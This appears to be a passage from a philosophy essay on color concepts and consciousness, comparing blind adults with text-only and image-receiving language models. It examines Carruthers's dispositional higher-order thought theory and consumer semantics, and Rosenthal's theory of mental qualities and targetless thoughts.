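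A text-only model has no such fixed points. Its word "tomato" depends on text just as much as "red" does, so only the history of the words, the model's users or its training on human preferences could connect either word to the world. This difference matters most to anyone who thinks that inferences fix the content of less basic concepts once other concepts have their own content. Chalmers lists color concepts among the basic ones, but a blind person might have RED as a less basic concept built on concepts from touch, hearing and so on, whereas the model has no perceptual concepts to build it on.

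Blind people also have more control than language models over what they learn. A blind adult can choose whom to ask about a shirt, ask again in better light, and remember which friend was wrong last time. She has reasons to care about the answer, since she may want her clothes to match. A model in training learns from whatever text its developers supply. If someone later tells it about a shirt, it might ask a question, but it cannot consult anyone else unless its developers have given it tools to do so.

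Blind people also learn from much less language than text-only models do. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A blind person and a text-only model may therefore give the same answer about color for different reasons. The model can rely on faint patterns across all that text, while the person must learn more from each remark, perhaps with help from what she knows about objects and other people's purposes. On a theory that defines concepts only by their inferential roles, this difference doesn't matter if the resulting roles are the same.

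In *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data*, Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-4 could identify objects in photographs from other people's descriptions. They gave it the tags that people had attached to each photograph, such as "aquarium" and "saltwater" for a picture of a crab, and removed the answer wherever it appeared. GPT-4 identified the object in 70 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for a version that received the pictures themselves. The tags resemble what a blind person might learn from a careless helper, but the comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 may have learned from images in training, and the task was to recognize objects, not colors.

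### Models that receive images

A verdict on text-only models does not apply to a model that receives pictures from a camera. Red things can affect that model's internal states without anyone describing them, so there is a stronger case that its own responses lawfully link it to color. It can also make something like a language-entry move when it is shown a picture of a tomato and answers "red."

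These responses are reliable for some colors but not for others. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed color chips to several fairly small models that accept images. On 111 typical examples of basic colors, the models' names matched people's for 83 to 100 percent of the chips. On a full set of 330 chips, agreement with two computational models of human color naming ranged from 64 to 83 percent. A causal theorist can tolerate such mistakes, just as she tolerates mistakes by people who see poorly.

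If having color concepts requires experience, giving a model a camera may not be enough. The camera provides information about color, but the model could have that information without the visual experience that Peacocke's condition for RED requires, as in idealized blindsight. It could therefore name every color chip correctly and still fail the condition.

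## Why Carruthers's theory rules out a purely causal account

A mind or a machine can have information about colors without consciously seeing them. On the version of higher-order thought theory Peter Carruthers once defended, consciously seeing a color also requires an ability to think about one's percepts as experiences. In *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)*, a chapter of *Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000), Carruthers argues that this ability changes what a person's percepts represent, even when she isn't using it. His argument needs a claim about content that Fodor denies, so it is incompatible with a purely causal theory.

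### A percept with two contents

Someone looking at a tomato is in a perceptual state, or percept, that represents its color. According to Carruthers, some percepts enter a short-term memory store that several other systems in the mind can draw on. He calls these systems the percept's consumers. They include systems that form beliefs about the tomato and decide what to do with it, and a mind-reading system that forms thoughts about other people's mental states and one's own. In *Explaining the phenomena*, Carruthers cites evidence that other percepts guide the details of our movements without entering the store or being conscious.

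Percepts in the store are "analog" in the sense that they vary more finely than the person's concepts. She can see that two tomatoes are slightly different reds without having a concept of either shade.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. A percept of red in the store is available to a system that can judge, directly from the percept, "I am experiencing red."
2. What a mental state represents depends partly on what its consumers can do with it.
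3. So the percept represents an experience of red as well as the color red.
4. A percept with this second content is phenomenally conscious, which means that there is something it is like to have it.

To judge "I am experiencing red", a person must understand that things can seem different from how they are. Carruthers thinks that if she can already recognize red things by sight, this understanding gives her the concept EXPERIENCE OF RED with almost no further effort. Whenever she would judge by looking that a wall is red, she may also judge that it seems red. If she then learns that the wall is white and lit by a red lamp, she takes back the first judgment but can keep the second.

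The percept has both contents as soon as the mind-reading system can use it, even if the person never thinks about her experience. It is unclear how a thought that never occurs could affect what an experience is like. When someone does think "what a vivid experience", the vividness seems to explain the thought, not the other way round.

Carruthers answers with an example about belief. Suppose a woman hears a forecast that the afternoon will be cold and wet, and believes it. She has this belief even if she never draws the separate conclusion that it will be wet. But it counts as a belief that it will be cold and wet only because she is disposed to draw such conclusions. If she does draw this one, her earlier belief explains why. Similarly, the disposition to judge "I am experiencing red" helps give the percept its second content, and that content can explain the judgment when the perceiver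 makes it.

The example shows how unused dispositions could help determine content, but it is less clear that they could add a second content to a percept. The woman's belief already includes "It will be wet", whereas "I am experiencing red" is not part of the information that the tomato is red. A critic could say that the mind-reading system merely reacts to the percept's occurrence, without making the percept represent that occurrence. Carruthers needs the more specific claim that being able to classify a state directly as an experience makes the state represent itself as one.

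Carruthers also has to limit which inferences count. In *Conscious experience versus conscious thought*, he notes that if distant inferences counted, a person's percept of a fruit might represent it as ripening in July or as Aunt Anne's favorite. He counts only immediate inferences, which do not depend on further beliefs, so that his theory does not lead to holism.

### Why a causal link is not enough

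Carruthers uses "consumer semantics" for any theory on which a mental state's content depends partly on what the systems that use the state can do with it. The term covers Block's and Peacocke's theories, which appeal to a state's role in thinking, and Millikan's, which appeals to biological function. He says it excludes only purely causal or informational theories, such as Fodor's.

Suppose that a percept represents red only because red things lawfully cause it. A child who has this percept then learns to think about experiences. Tomatoes still cause the percept in the same circumstances and by the same route through the eye. Although the child can now think about her percept, nothing that fixes its content has changed, so it has not gained a second content besides red. The argument therefore fails at its third step, and Carruthers's theory can no longer explain what makes the percept conscious.

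A causal theorist might reply that the percept already carried information about the experience. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, and the probability that a person is having a percept of red, given that the percept is occurring, is trivially 1. But this is true of every percept, including the unconscious ones that guide movement. If carrying this information were enough for the second content, every percept would have that content, and it could not explain why only some are conscious. Carruthers holds that a state that carries information about an experience is a thought about that experience only if the mind also uses the state in the right way.

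A causal theorist can still accept a higher-order thought theory like Rosenthal's, on which a percept is conscious only if a thought such as "I am experiencing red" actually occurs. She can say that this thought is about experiences of red because they lawfully cause it, so the percept itself needs no second content. Carruthers cannot use this solution, because on his theory a percept can be conscious even when no such thought occurs.

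Carruthers denies that causes are enough to determine content, but his own theory still gives them a part. He says that an account of what makes a percept one of red will include the fact that red things cause it, and that long-armed inferential roles include such causes. A percept with the content "experience of red" must also be a fine-grained representation of red, of a kind that red things normally cause.

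### The same thought at two and at four

Carruthers needs a reason to accept consumer semantics that does not depend on his theory of consciousness, or he would beg the question. He finds one in child development. He imagines a mental symbol of the form "a sees b", first in a two-year-old and then in a four-year-old.

According to the psychologists Henry Wellman and Josef Perner, a child between about 18 months and three years old can follow another person's line of sight and work out what that person will or won't know. But she treats seeing as simple contact with an object, and assumes that anyone who has this contact knows everything about the object that she does. Carruthers describes experiments in which the psychologist Marjorie Taylor showed children a picture with all but a small part hidden, such as part of an elephant's toenail. The children guessed wrong about what it was. Taylor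 then showed them the whole picture, covered it again and asked what someone who had been out of the room would see in it. Younger children said that the person would see an elephant.

By the age of four, though Carruthers thinks it may be considerably earlier, most children understand that seeing something puts a person in a state that can be misleading and that represents only some aspects of the thing. For the two-year-old, Carruthers suggests, "a sees b" means something like "A is in visual contact with B". For the four-year-old, it means roughly that looking at B has produced a state of mind in A that represents only what A can see of B. The same sorts of events cause the symbol at both ages, so he concludes that the child's new powers of inference have changed its content. The four-year-old does not have to be drawing the new inferences at the time for the symbol to have its new content.

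Carruthers credits the philosopher Andrew Woodfield with another description of the change. At both ages, "a sees b" means that A sees B, in the full adult sense, but the two-year-old does not yet know much about seeing. This description suits a causal theorist, for whom content stays the same as long as its causes do. Similarly, the desert-dweller who thinks that grass is yellow seems to be wrong about grass rather than to mean something different by "green".

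Carruthers replies that anyone who describes the change in this way takes on all the problems of causal theories. He adds that developmental psychologists describe it differently. They look for laws about how children's beliefs and other attitudes are related, and if different laws hold for thoughts about seeing at two and at four, they treat those thoughts as having different contents. Carruthers believes that the properties that really exist are those that would appear in a completed science. So if developmental psychologists distinguish contents by their role in thinking, we should take seriously the idea that this is how contents really differ.

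This reply is not decisive. Developmental psychology is far from complete, and psychologists could state the same laws in terms of what children believe about seeing, without saying that the content of their thoughts changes. Taylor's results fit both descriptions. It is also unclear how much reasoning has to differ before the content differs. Blind adults who don't know that bananas are yellow reason differently about bananas, but this hardly shows that they have a different concept YELLOW. Carruthers can say that knowing that sight can mislead is more central to the concept of seeing than knowing that bananas are yellow is to YELLOW. However, this requires the sort of distinction between inferences that holists say nobody can draw in a principled way.

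Consumer semantics can be either inferential or teleological (based on biological function, like Millikan's), and Carruthers says that either kind would support his argument. He finds the inferential kind more plausible, on which a state's content depends on the inferences and judgments it can lead to, whether or not evolution selected them. Botterill and Carruthers argue generally for this preference in *The Philosophy of Psychology* (1999).

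The inferential version also makes the argument about experience easier to defend. Carruthers thinks mind-reading evolved to help our ancestors deal with one another. A teleological theorist would therefore have to show that thinking about one's own color experiences is one of the uses evolution gave color percepts, or derives from one of them. An inferential-role theorist only has to show that people can use their percepts in this way.

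### Whether a percept's content depends on its use

"A sees b" is a thought, not a percept, so someone could accept consumer semantics for thoughts but keep a purely causal theory of percepts. Carruthers replies that causal theories have trouble explaining why a percept represents a red surface rather than a state of the retina. In his view, it represents the surface because the perceiver can use it to direct her thoughts and actions toward the surface.

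He also appeals to experiments with inverting lenses. At first, wearers see everything upside down and move clumsily, but if they are free to move around, he says, things eventually look upright again. The input is the same as when they first put the lenses on, so Carruthers concludes that changes in the systems that plan and control action have changed what the percepts represent. Once wearers have adapted, things look upright to them even when they are sitting still and thinking about something else.

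The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of blind people who use a device that turns video camera images into patterns of touch on the back or tongue. At first, they feel only a gentle tickling. After controlling the camera themselves for a while, they may say that a round object seems to be moving towards them.

A causal theorist can accept these results by saying that practice creates new perceptual states, which represent approaching objects because such objects now reliably cause them. Learning to act would then help establish the causal link but would not be part of what gives the states their content. Both examples also concern the positions and movements of objects, which guide action more directly than color does.

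Carruthers discusses an imaginary case closer to color, in which a device in a man's eyes makes hotter things look whiter, so his percepts of white carry information about heat. Once he knows this, he starts to judge that white-looking things are hot. If use determined content, his percepts of white should become percepts of heat, but it seems that hot things would still look white to him. Carruthers replies that the man still recognizes white first and then infers heat, so the immediate inference has not changed.

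Carruthers thinks the man's experience might well be different, though not completely, if he lost his color concepts or had worn the device from birth. Very hot things could still dazzle him, as bright white things do. But if someone secretly removed the device, a person dressed in white would seem to him to glow from within.

Carruthers does not settle how much of a percept's content depends on its causes and how much on its uses. He says his argument needs only some of that content to depend on uses, but it also matters which part does. Someone might agree that use determines whether things look upright, or whether a percept represents a tomato or the retina, and still deny that use can make a percept of red represent an experience.

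### Objections to the dispositional theory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Rowlands, David Jehle and Uriah Kriegel object that what an experience is like seems to be an actual feature of it, whereas on Carruthers's theory it is a disposition to cause higher-order thoughts. The encyclopedia's reply is that the objection would also count against Michael Tye's theory, on which a percept is conscious if it is poised to affect belief and reasoning, because being poised is a disposition too. This reply won't satisfy someone who rejects Tye's theory for the same reason.

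Carruthers also considers the objection that his explanation is empty. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it is a soporific explains nothing, since a soporific is just something that causes sleep. Similarly, saying that people judge that they are experiencing red because their percepts have the content "experience of red" may seem empty if having this content just means tending to cause that judgment. Carruthers replies that it means more, because the percept must also represent red in a fine-grained way and be of a kind that red things normally cause. But he concedes that his theory does not explain why people make judgments about their experiences at all.

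The theory may also count too many states as conscious. Suppose the visual system had its own mechanism for recognizing experiences. The theory would then count percepts available to that mechanism as conscious, even if the person could not report them or use them to decide what to do. Carruthers accepts this consequence but thinks it very unlikely that such a mechanism evolved.

One can also accept consumer semantics and still ask why the consumers must include a mind-reading system. As Pérez notes in *Why should our mind-reading abilities be involved in the explanation* (2008), mind-reading has no special role in Tye's theory, which requires only that a percept be ready for use in forming beliefs or making decisions. Carruthers's conclusion therefore needs both consumer semantics and an argument that a theory like Tye's leaves something out.

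### Carruthers's change of mind

Tye's theory is first-order, meaning that a conscious percept must represent the world but need not represent the experience of it. In *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*, Carruthers argues that first-order theories can't adequately account for our recognitional concepts of experience or explain why only some percepts are phenomenally conscious. The philosopher Robert Lurz objected that Carruthers's arguments for his dispositional theory beg the question against first-order theories, use important concepts in more than one sense, or rely on doubtful claims about our ability to tell which animals are conscious.

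Carruthers's *In Defence of First-Order Representationalism* (2017) defends first-order theories against his own earlier attack. Closer To Truth's *Carruthers's First-Order Representationalism* quotes him on his two main arguments: "Neither argument now seems to me to have been successful." He says there is extensive evidence that conscious experience occurs together with the global broadcasting of first-order contents, which makes them available to many systems in the brain. He now prefers a first-order theory to any higher-order theory because it accommodates this evidence most easily.

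This change of mind does little to support a purely causal theory of content. The arguments he withdrew were about whether consciousness requires a second content, not whether content depends on use. Anyone who still thinks that a percept gains a second content just by being available to higher-order thought needs consumer semantics. But a first-order theorist can say that a percept represents red because red things cause it and is conscious because the brain broadcasts it. If she is right, facts about consciousness don't favor either kind of theory of content.

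### What the theory implies about the three speakers

On the dispositional theory, learning to think about experiences enriches percepts a person already has but does not create them. A conscious experience of red therefore requires both a percept of red and the ability to think of it as an experience. Carruthers's later theory drops the second requirement.

| | Has percepts of red? | Can think about experiences as such? | Consciously experiences red, on the theory of 2000? | On his later theory? |
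|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sighted two-year-old | Yes | Not yet, if Wellman and Perner are right | No | Yes, if her brain broadcasts the percept |
| Adult blind from birth | No | Yes | No | No |
| Text-only language model | No | Doubtful | No | No |

The two theories disagree about the two-year-old but agree about the blind adult. The blind adult understands that things can look different from how they are, and her mind-reading system has access to her percepts of touch, sound and smell. Those percepts are conscious on either theory. But she has no percept of red, and she can't gain one by making correct inferences about red.

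A blind adult could still have the concept EXPERIENCE OF RED. Carruthers distinguishes a theoretical concept of this experience, which includes some theory such as the idea that red things normally cause it, from a purely recognitional concept, which its owner could express only as "this experience". He holds that having the recognitional concept depends on having the theoretical one, but not the reverse. She could therefore have the theoretical concept and use it to think about other people's experiences, but she could not recognize such an experience in herself. In *Phenomenal concepts and higher-order experiences*, Carruthers explains that a percept's second content guides the person who applies the recognitional concept, and the blind adult has no percept with that content.

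If a blind adult came to believe she was experiencing red, perhaps because a surgeon had wrongly told her an operation had worked, she would be mistaken. On the dispositional theory, the second content belongs to the percept itself, so it cannot occur without the percept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

This verdict might change if she used a device that turned colors into patterns of touch on her tongue and, after months of practice, things at a distance simply came to seem red or green to her. If the experiments with cameras and touch support Carruthers's view of content, her percepts of touch might come to represent colors, and she would then have a conscious experience of red of some kind. But it would probably not be like a sighted person's. Carruthers suggests, in the case of the man who sees heat, that a percept has the same content as an ordinary percept of white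 if it would lead a normally sighted person to judge "that seems white". By this test, the blind woman's percept would differ from an ordinary percept of red, because a sighted person who had not practiced with the device would feel only a tickle.

A text-only model may correctly infer that a white wall under a red lamp seems red but isn't. When a person makes such inferences, they help show that she has the sort of mind-reading system the theory requires. But the model draws its conclusion from a description of the wall, and it has no percept for the inference to enrich.

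The model's internal states for color codes could not substitute for percepts in Carruthers's theory, even if they were analog in his sense. The codes distinguish 256 × 256 × 256 colors, or nearly 17 million, far more than there are color words. If the model's states varied as finely as the codes, they would be analog, since they would vary more finely than its color concepts. But Carruthers requires a perceptual state of a kind that red things normally cause. The model has these states because someone wrote a code, which is only a description of a color, however precise.

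A model that receives images comes closer, because colored things can affect its states through a camera. On the dispositional theory, it would also need to be able to judge directly from such a state that it was experiencing red. Saying "the wall looks red to me" would be poor evidence of this ability, because the model could have learned from text that people say this about walls under red lamps.

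## Rosenthal's theory and thoughts about experiences one does not have

Carruthers's dispositional theory explains a conscious percept by the percept's own content, whereas Rosenthal's theory explains it by a separate thought. That thought might therefore occur without the percept, perhaps even in someone who has never had such a percept. An adult blind from birth could have the thought only if she had the concepts in it, so whether she could have it depends partly on what Rosenthal's theory requires for having those concepts.

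### How discrimination fixes mental qualities

Rosenthal thinks the state of seeing a red tomato has a property, mental red, that is different from the red of the tomato. Mental red enables the perceiver to tell red things from things of other colors. It is one of many mental qualities, and a state that has it may or may not be conscious.

Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, begins his account of mental qualities with the stimuli that a person can tell apart, whereas many philosophers think we can learn about these qualities only by having them and noticing what they are like. Two color chips are just noticeably different for her if she can tell them apart but could not if they were physically any more similar. People's answers vary from trial to trial, so experimenters count two chips as different for her if, in a certain share of trials, such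 as half, she says they differ.

Suppose we show a person a red chip and change its color slightly in every direction until she can just tell the new chips from the old one. We do the same with each new chip, and stop when a further change produces something she can't see at all. The result is a quality space, in which every color she can distinguish has a place. It has three dimensions, for hue, saturation and brightness. The number of steps between two colors measures how similar they are, without anyone having to judge similarity. If a certain red is 20 steps from a certain orange and 90 from a certain green, it is more like the orange.

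Rosenthal does not expect anyone to build a space this way, because it would take far too long. Researchers can get a usable approximation by asking people which of two samples is more like a third. But he thinks just noticeable differences explain what mental qualities are. A person can tell two chips apart by looking only if seeing them puts her in states with different mental qualities. So each color in the space has a matching mental quality, and these qualities have the same order as the colors. Mental red is the quality whose place in this order corresponds to red's place among the colors.

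Asking people to compare their mental qualities directly would be less reliable. An experimenter can show the same chip twice but cannot be sure that it produces the same mental quality both times. People are also slower and less accurate at matching how colors look to them than at matching the colors of objects.

People sometimes register differences they don't notice. Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, describes an experiment in which Diana Raffman showed people two adjacent patches that were identical or differed by less than they could consciously detect. Participants who judged the patches to be the same then adjusted a disk to match them. Their settings followed the patches' wavelengths fairly systematically, including differences they had missed. The experiment is good evidence that discrimination is finer than awareness, but because everyone consciously saw the patches,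 it doesn't show that mental qualities occur in wholly unconscious perception. For that, Rosenthal relies on cases like blindsight, which Byrne, in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, thinks may just be very poor conscious vision.

Rosenthal also argues that a swap of mental red and mental green would be detectable. If the quality space is asymmetrical, a swap would change the number of steps between qualities, which tests could detect. He adds that a symmetrical space would not distinguish the qualities on one side from those on the other. This is doubtful, because in the symmetrical circle of four colors considered earlier, red and green have matching relations to the other colors but are still many steps apart. His argument does not need this claim if, as he believes, no known sense has a symmetrical space.

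A stimulus does not always produce its usual quality. For example, a gray picture of a banana can produce mental yellow. The quality counts as mental yellow because of its general role in telling yellow things from others, not because of its cause on that occasion. This role resembles the lawful link that causal theories require. But Berger and Brown point out in *Rosenthal's Representationalism* that causal theories allow for a creature that sees only one color. Rosenthal's theory rules this out, because mental red is the quality that distinguishes red from neighboring colors.

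An adult blind from birth cannot tell colors apart by sight, so on this account she has no mental colors, though she has mental qualities of sound, touch, taste and smell.

### How people describe their experiences

A higher-order thought has to describe the state it is about. Rosenthal holds that it describes a mental quality by its position relative to other mental qualities. He points out that people often cannot distinguish two similar hues when they see them one after the other, but can easily do so when they see them together. People also describe their experiences by naming what typically produces them, as when someone says that her experience is like seeing a canary, or closer to seeing a lemon.

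These descriptions can be very precise. In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal (2025) hold that a person can pick out any shade she can see with comparative concepts, even though nobody has a separate concept for every shade. These include being brighter than another color, closer to one neighbor than to another, or close to the color of a familiar object. She might think of a shade as slightly darker and more orange than a ripe tomato, and of her experience as the kind she has when she sees that shade. According to Berger and Brown, the concepts in the thought affect what the experience is like, so the thought "I see crimson" produces a different experience from "I see red".

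Comparisons can also convey an unfamiliar quality. Rosenthal says that describing a mental quality to someone who has never had it seems impossible only if we try to describe it on its own. This is plausible for a person who has seen orange and purple but not red, since she can start from qualities she knows, but less so for someone who has never seen any color. Any two colors are connected by a series of just noticeable steps, but no such series leads from a color to a sound or a texture. For a blind adult, every comparison therefore relates one color quality she has never had to another. Locke's blind man compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet, and Rosenthal's theory explains why that comparison did not locate scarlet in the color space for him. A blind adult who knows the order of the colors can still think of a quality as the one between mental orange and mental purple, but it is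 unclear whether this is enough for the concept that a sighted person uses when she thinks that she is experiencing red.

Byrne doubts that there is any mental red to describe. He argues that if people could easily notice it, they would have a word for it. Rosenthal claims that they do, because "red" has a second meaning when it applies to experiences. Byrne replies that "red experience" is a philosopher's idiom, like "red tape", so we can't work out a meaning for "red" from it. People do call afterimages red, but they can also say that an afterimage is exactly the same shade as a tomato. If "red" had a different meaning for each, this should sound as odd as "You and a low-carb diet are both healthy." On Rosenthal's theory, everyone who consciously sees red has a thought about mental red, so Byrne thinks the theory cannot allow mental qualities to be hard to notice. He concludes that there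 are no mental qualities.

Even if Byrne is right about the word, people might have thoughts about mental red without a word for it, especially since most higher-order thoughts are unconscious. Berger and Brown also suggest expressing the thought without naming mental red, as "I am aware of perceptible red in a distinctively visual way." This seems to require only the concepts of the color and of being visually aware of something. If so, a blind adult who has RED and understands verbs of seeing may already have the concepts needed for the thought.

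### What fixes the concepts in the thought

Mental qualities are not concepts. Mental red cannot combine with other mental qualities to form a thought, and it does not imply that anything is not green. A person can think "I am not experiencing red", but no arrangement of mental colors could represent the absence of red. So an account of what makes a quality mental red does not explain what makes a concept the concept EXPERIENCE OF RED, even if that concept applies to states that have the quality.

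Berger and Rosenthal say that when a sighted person's visual state has mental red, she is disposed to think that something red is present. They call this connection quasi-inferential because, like an inference, it leads fairly reliably from one mental state to another, but it starts from a state that contains no concepts. It closely resembles the language-entry move from seeing a tomato to saying "that is red". An inferential-role theorist could make this disposition a condition for having the concept RED, but Berger and Rosenthal use it only to explain how perception leads to thought.

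They consider the objection that infants and animals perceive things but may lack concepts, and reply that it usually relies on requirements for having concepts that are too strict, such as a high standard of rationality or even the ability to speak. They remain neutral about what having concepts does require, but as an illustration they mention "one available view", on which the ability to infer one thought from another is sufficient. On that view, an infant or a bird that made such inferences would have concepts even if it could not speak.

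This view does not yet determine which concepts the infant or the bird has. A creature could be good at inferring where food is and have no concept of color. To apply the view to RED, we have to add that someone has this concept if she can make the inferences characteristic of it. Berger and Rosenthal cite Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* for the view, but Peacocke's condition for RED also requires a disposition to judge on the basis of visual experience. So their illustration does not commit them to saying that inference is enough for color concepts.

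Rosenthal may take a position on this elsewhere. His *Selected Publications*, dated June 2026, lists a paper called "The Content of Thoughts" as forthcoming.

### Thoughts about states that do not exist

Berger and Brown say that, on Rosenthal's theory, a person has a conscious experience if and only if she has a suitable higher-order thought. The thought must assert that she is in a particular mental state, so doubting or wondering whether she sees red is not enough. It also must not rest on a conscious inference. If she has a suitable thought that she sees red, it seems to her that she sees red, even if she is not in any state of seeing red. In that case, her thought is targetless.

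Rosenthal accepts this possibility because he takes consciousness to be the way a person's mental life appears to her. Appearances can be wrong about the world, and he sees no good reason to think they cannot also be wrong about the mind. A targetless thought would be like hallucinating a tomato, except that the perceptual state is missing rather than the tomato.

A critic can ask which state is conscious when a person has a higher-order thought that she is seeing red but is not in that state. Rosenthal answers that it is the state she thinks she is in, even if that state is merely notional and exists only in the content of her thought. Richard Brown prefers to say that the higher-order thought itself is the conscious experience, while Jacob Berger says that, strictly speaking, the person is conscious, not any of her states. On all three accounts, the thought is enough for it to seem to her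 that she sees red.

Critics including Ned Block and Karen Neander think targetless thoughts are a fatal problem for the theory. Neander and Joseph Levine consider a related case in which someone's visual state has mental red, but she has a higher-order thought that she is seeing green. Levine argues that if it seems to her that she sees green, the mental quality does nothing, and if it seems to her that she sees red, the thought does nothing. Rosenthal replies that the thought determines what the experience is like for her, so she would sincerely report seeing green. The mental quality, he says, affects her other responses, so tests might show that she was quicker to respond to red things.

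In a 2011 reply to Block, which Byrne quotes, Rosenthal says that for there to be something it is like to be in a state is just for it to seem to the person that she is in it. Byrne objects that the phrase "what it is like for someone" does not imply this. To ask what leaving the European Union will be like for the United Kingdom is to ask how leaving will affect it, not how anything will appear to it. Rosenthal can appeal to the transitivity principle, but this shows at most that awareness of a state is necessary for the state to be conscious, not that the awareness would be enough if the state did not exist.

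Rosenthal's best evidence comes from change blindness, in which people fail to notice a large change in what they are looking at. John Grimes altered pictures while people's eyes were moving, when almost no information from the retina reaches the visual cortex. When a prominent part of one picture changed from green to red, 18 percent of viewers missed it. Once their eyes had stopped moving, their visual systems must have been responding to red, but Rosenthal thinks it still seemed to them that they were seeing green. It may instead have seemed to them that they were seeing red, and they failed to notice the difference. However, in a later replication, some people who missed a change said that they were still seeing what had been there before.

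These people seem to have misdescribed a state they were in, whereas a targetless thought is about a state that does not exist. Rosenthal (2026) calls the missing state "arguably simply a special case" of misdescription. But the people in Grimes's experiment had seen something green a moment earlier, and a trace of that visual state might have lasted and produced the impression of green. A person who has never seen anything has no earlier visual state that could leave such a trace. So the experiments give some support to the claim that awareness can be mistaken about visual states, but little to the claim that it could produce an experience of color by itself.

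### An argument about a blind speaker

Combining the theory with the view that inference is sufficient for concepts leads to a surprising conclusion about an adult blind from birth:

1. If someone has a suitable higher-order thought that she sees red, it seems to her that she sees red, even if she is in no such state.
2. A blind adult who has mastered the inferences about red and about seeing has the concepts that this thought requires.
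3. She could have the thought without being aware of inferring it from anything.
4. So it could seem to her, in just the way it does to a sighted person, that she sees red.

Only the first step comes entirely from Rosenthal's published theory. The second is a reconstruction that takes a view Berger and Rosenthal mention in connection with infants and animals and applies it to higher-order thoughts. The third combines a published requirement about inference with the claim that a blind adult could meet it, which is not part of the theory. Neither Berger and Rosenthal nor Berger and Brown draw the conclusion. The argument therefore tests whether Rosenthal's theory can remain neutral about concept possession, and does not report what he believes about blind people.

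The conclusion is about what is possible. The studies of blind adults give no reason to think that knowing a lot about color causes visual experiences. The theory does not imply that it would, because knowing what red is does not make anyone think that she is seeing it.

### Requiring a state for the thought to be about

One could reject the first step by requiring the visual state to exist. Rosenthal notes that his theory does not predict targetless thoughts, so its defenders could add that such thoughts never occur. This would satisfy a critic worried only about actual cases, but it would not answer one who asks what would happen if a blind adult did have the thought.

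A stronger requirement is that the thought produces an experience only when it is about a state the person is actually in. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro defends a theory of this kind, on which the first-order state is part of what makes an experience conscious. Berger and Brown object that it is hard to see how a thought could transfer consciousness to another state, since thinking about a table does not transfer any property to it. Gennaro's supporters need not accept that anything is transferred. A table can become famous without changing in itself, because enough people think about it, and a visual state might become conscious in a similar way.

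The requirement also has to specify what sort of state must exist. Suppose that a blind woman hears a trumpet and has a higher-order thought that describes her auditory state as seeing scarlet. The state her thought is about exists, but it is a state of hearing. If the requirement is met even when the thought misdescribes its target, as Rosenthal's account of change blindness implies, it would seem to her that she was seeing scarlet. If the thought has to describe its target correctly, the theory cannot explain how someone in Grimes's experiment could seem to see green while her visual state has mental red. To avoid both results, the requirement would have to allow mistakes about which color one is seeing but not about whether one is seeing or hearing, and there would have to be a reason for drawing the line there.

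### Requiring more than inference

Someone who wants to keep targetless thoughts can instead reject the second step, by holding that the concept EXPERIENCE OF RED requires a lawful link to mental red as well as the right inferences. A sighted person has such a link because mental red generally disposes her to think that she is seeing red. She can still have the thought when mental red is absent, just as she can think that a tomato is present when there is only a wax model. So the requirement allows sighted people to have targetless thoughts, but a blind adult who has never had mental red appears to lack the concept.

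But if the link can run through other people, the blind adult has one. When a sighted friend tells her "I'm seeing red", he usually says it because his visual state has mental red, and she believes him. Her concept EXPERIENCE OF RED is then linked to mental red in him, much as her concept RED is linked to the color of a shirt. A causal theory as permissive as Fodor's therefore does not block the argument. To block it, a causal theory must require a link to mental red in the thinker herself.

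Berger and Brown give a reason to exclude the link through friends. They hold that two people with the same higher-order thoughts have the same experiences, and that what is inside a person determines the content of those thoughts. If so, what happens in the friend's mind can't help determine what the blind adult's experience is like. But this does not exclude her inferences, because they are inside her. To reject the second step, we still need a reason why inferences are not enough.

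Defenders of phenomenal concepts could say that the thought must contain the disputed concept REDP. But this is circular if only someone who has consciously experienced red can have REDP. A child would need the concept to consciously see red for the first time, but could get it only after consciously seeing red. Rosenthal can avoid this circle because he holds that mental red can occur unconsciously. A child could first have visual states with mental red, then develop a concept that responds to them, and only then consciously see red as red.

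This response is probably the most attractive, because it explains why the blind adult differs from a sighted person who hallucinates. It fits the quasi-inferential connection that Berger and Rosenthal describe. It also agrees with Peacocke that a thinker must be able to respond to her own visual states. Peacocke's condition concerns the concept of the color, however, while this one can be limited to the concept of the experience. The blind adult could then have RED and know a great deal about what sighted people experience, but be unable to have the thought that would make it seem to her that she was seeing red.

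With this response, higher-order thought theory would no longer be neutral about concepts, and its defenders would also need to explain why the link matters. If a blind adult's thought has the same effects on her reasoning and reports as a sighted person's, it isn't obvious why lacking a link to some other state should change how things seem to her at that moment. Rosenthal could say that the link determines what the thought is about. But then how things seem to a person depends partly on what would cause her to have the thought on other occasions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the present thought is enough.

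### Whether anything could cause the thought

A defender of the theory might accept the first two steps and deny that a blind adult would ever have the thought without conscious inference. Sighted people's visual states dispose them to think that they are seeing red, and a blind adult has no visual states. If a surgeon wrongly told her that an operation had given her sight and that the object in front of her was red, she could infer that she was seeing red. This thought would not be suitable under the theory, because she would know that she had inferred it from what the surgeon said.

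But she might forget what he said and go on thinking that she was seeing red. Rosenthal excludes only inferences the thinker is aware of, so her thought would seem to qualify. It is hard to believe that forgetting where a belief came from could turn it into a visual experience. One could also exclude thoughts that began with a conscious inference the thinker has since forgotten, but this would not exclude a thought that began with an unconscious inference or some accident in the brain. Excluding unconscious inferences as well might rule out some ordinary higher-order thoughts, since nobody knows exactly how those arise.

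This response may explain why we shouldn't expect blind people to report seeing red, but it doesn't remove the possibility. If a theory of what heat is gave an absurd result for some temperature, it would be no defense that no one had ever produced that temperature. Rosenthal's theory is meant to explain what it is for something to seem a certain way to a person, so it should give an acceptable answer about the blind adult even if her case never arises.

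### Accepting the conclusion

Rosenthal could also accept that it would seem to the blind adult that she saw red. He regards a sincere report as the best evidence of how things seem to someone, and she would sincerely say that she was seeing red. His theory also predicts that, unlike a sighted person, she could not tell red from green by sight, and that tests would find no effect of mental red on her other responses. This is because she would lack the states that have these effects in sighted people.

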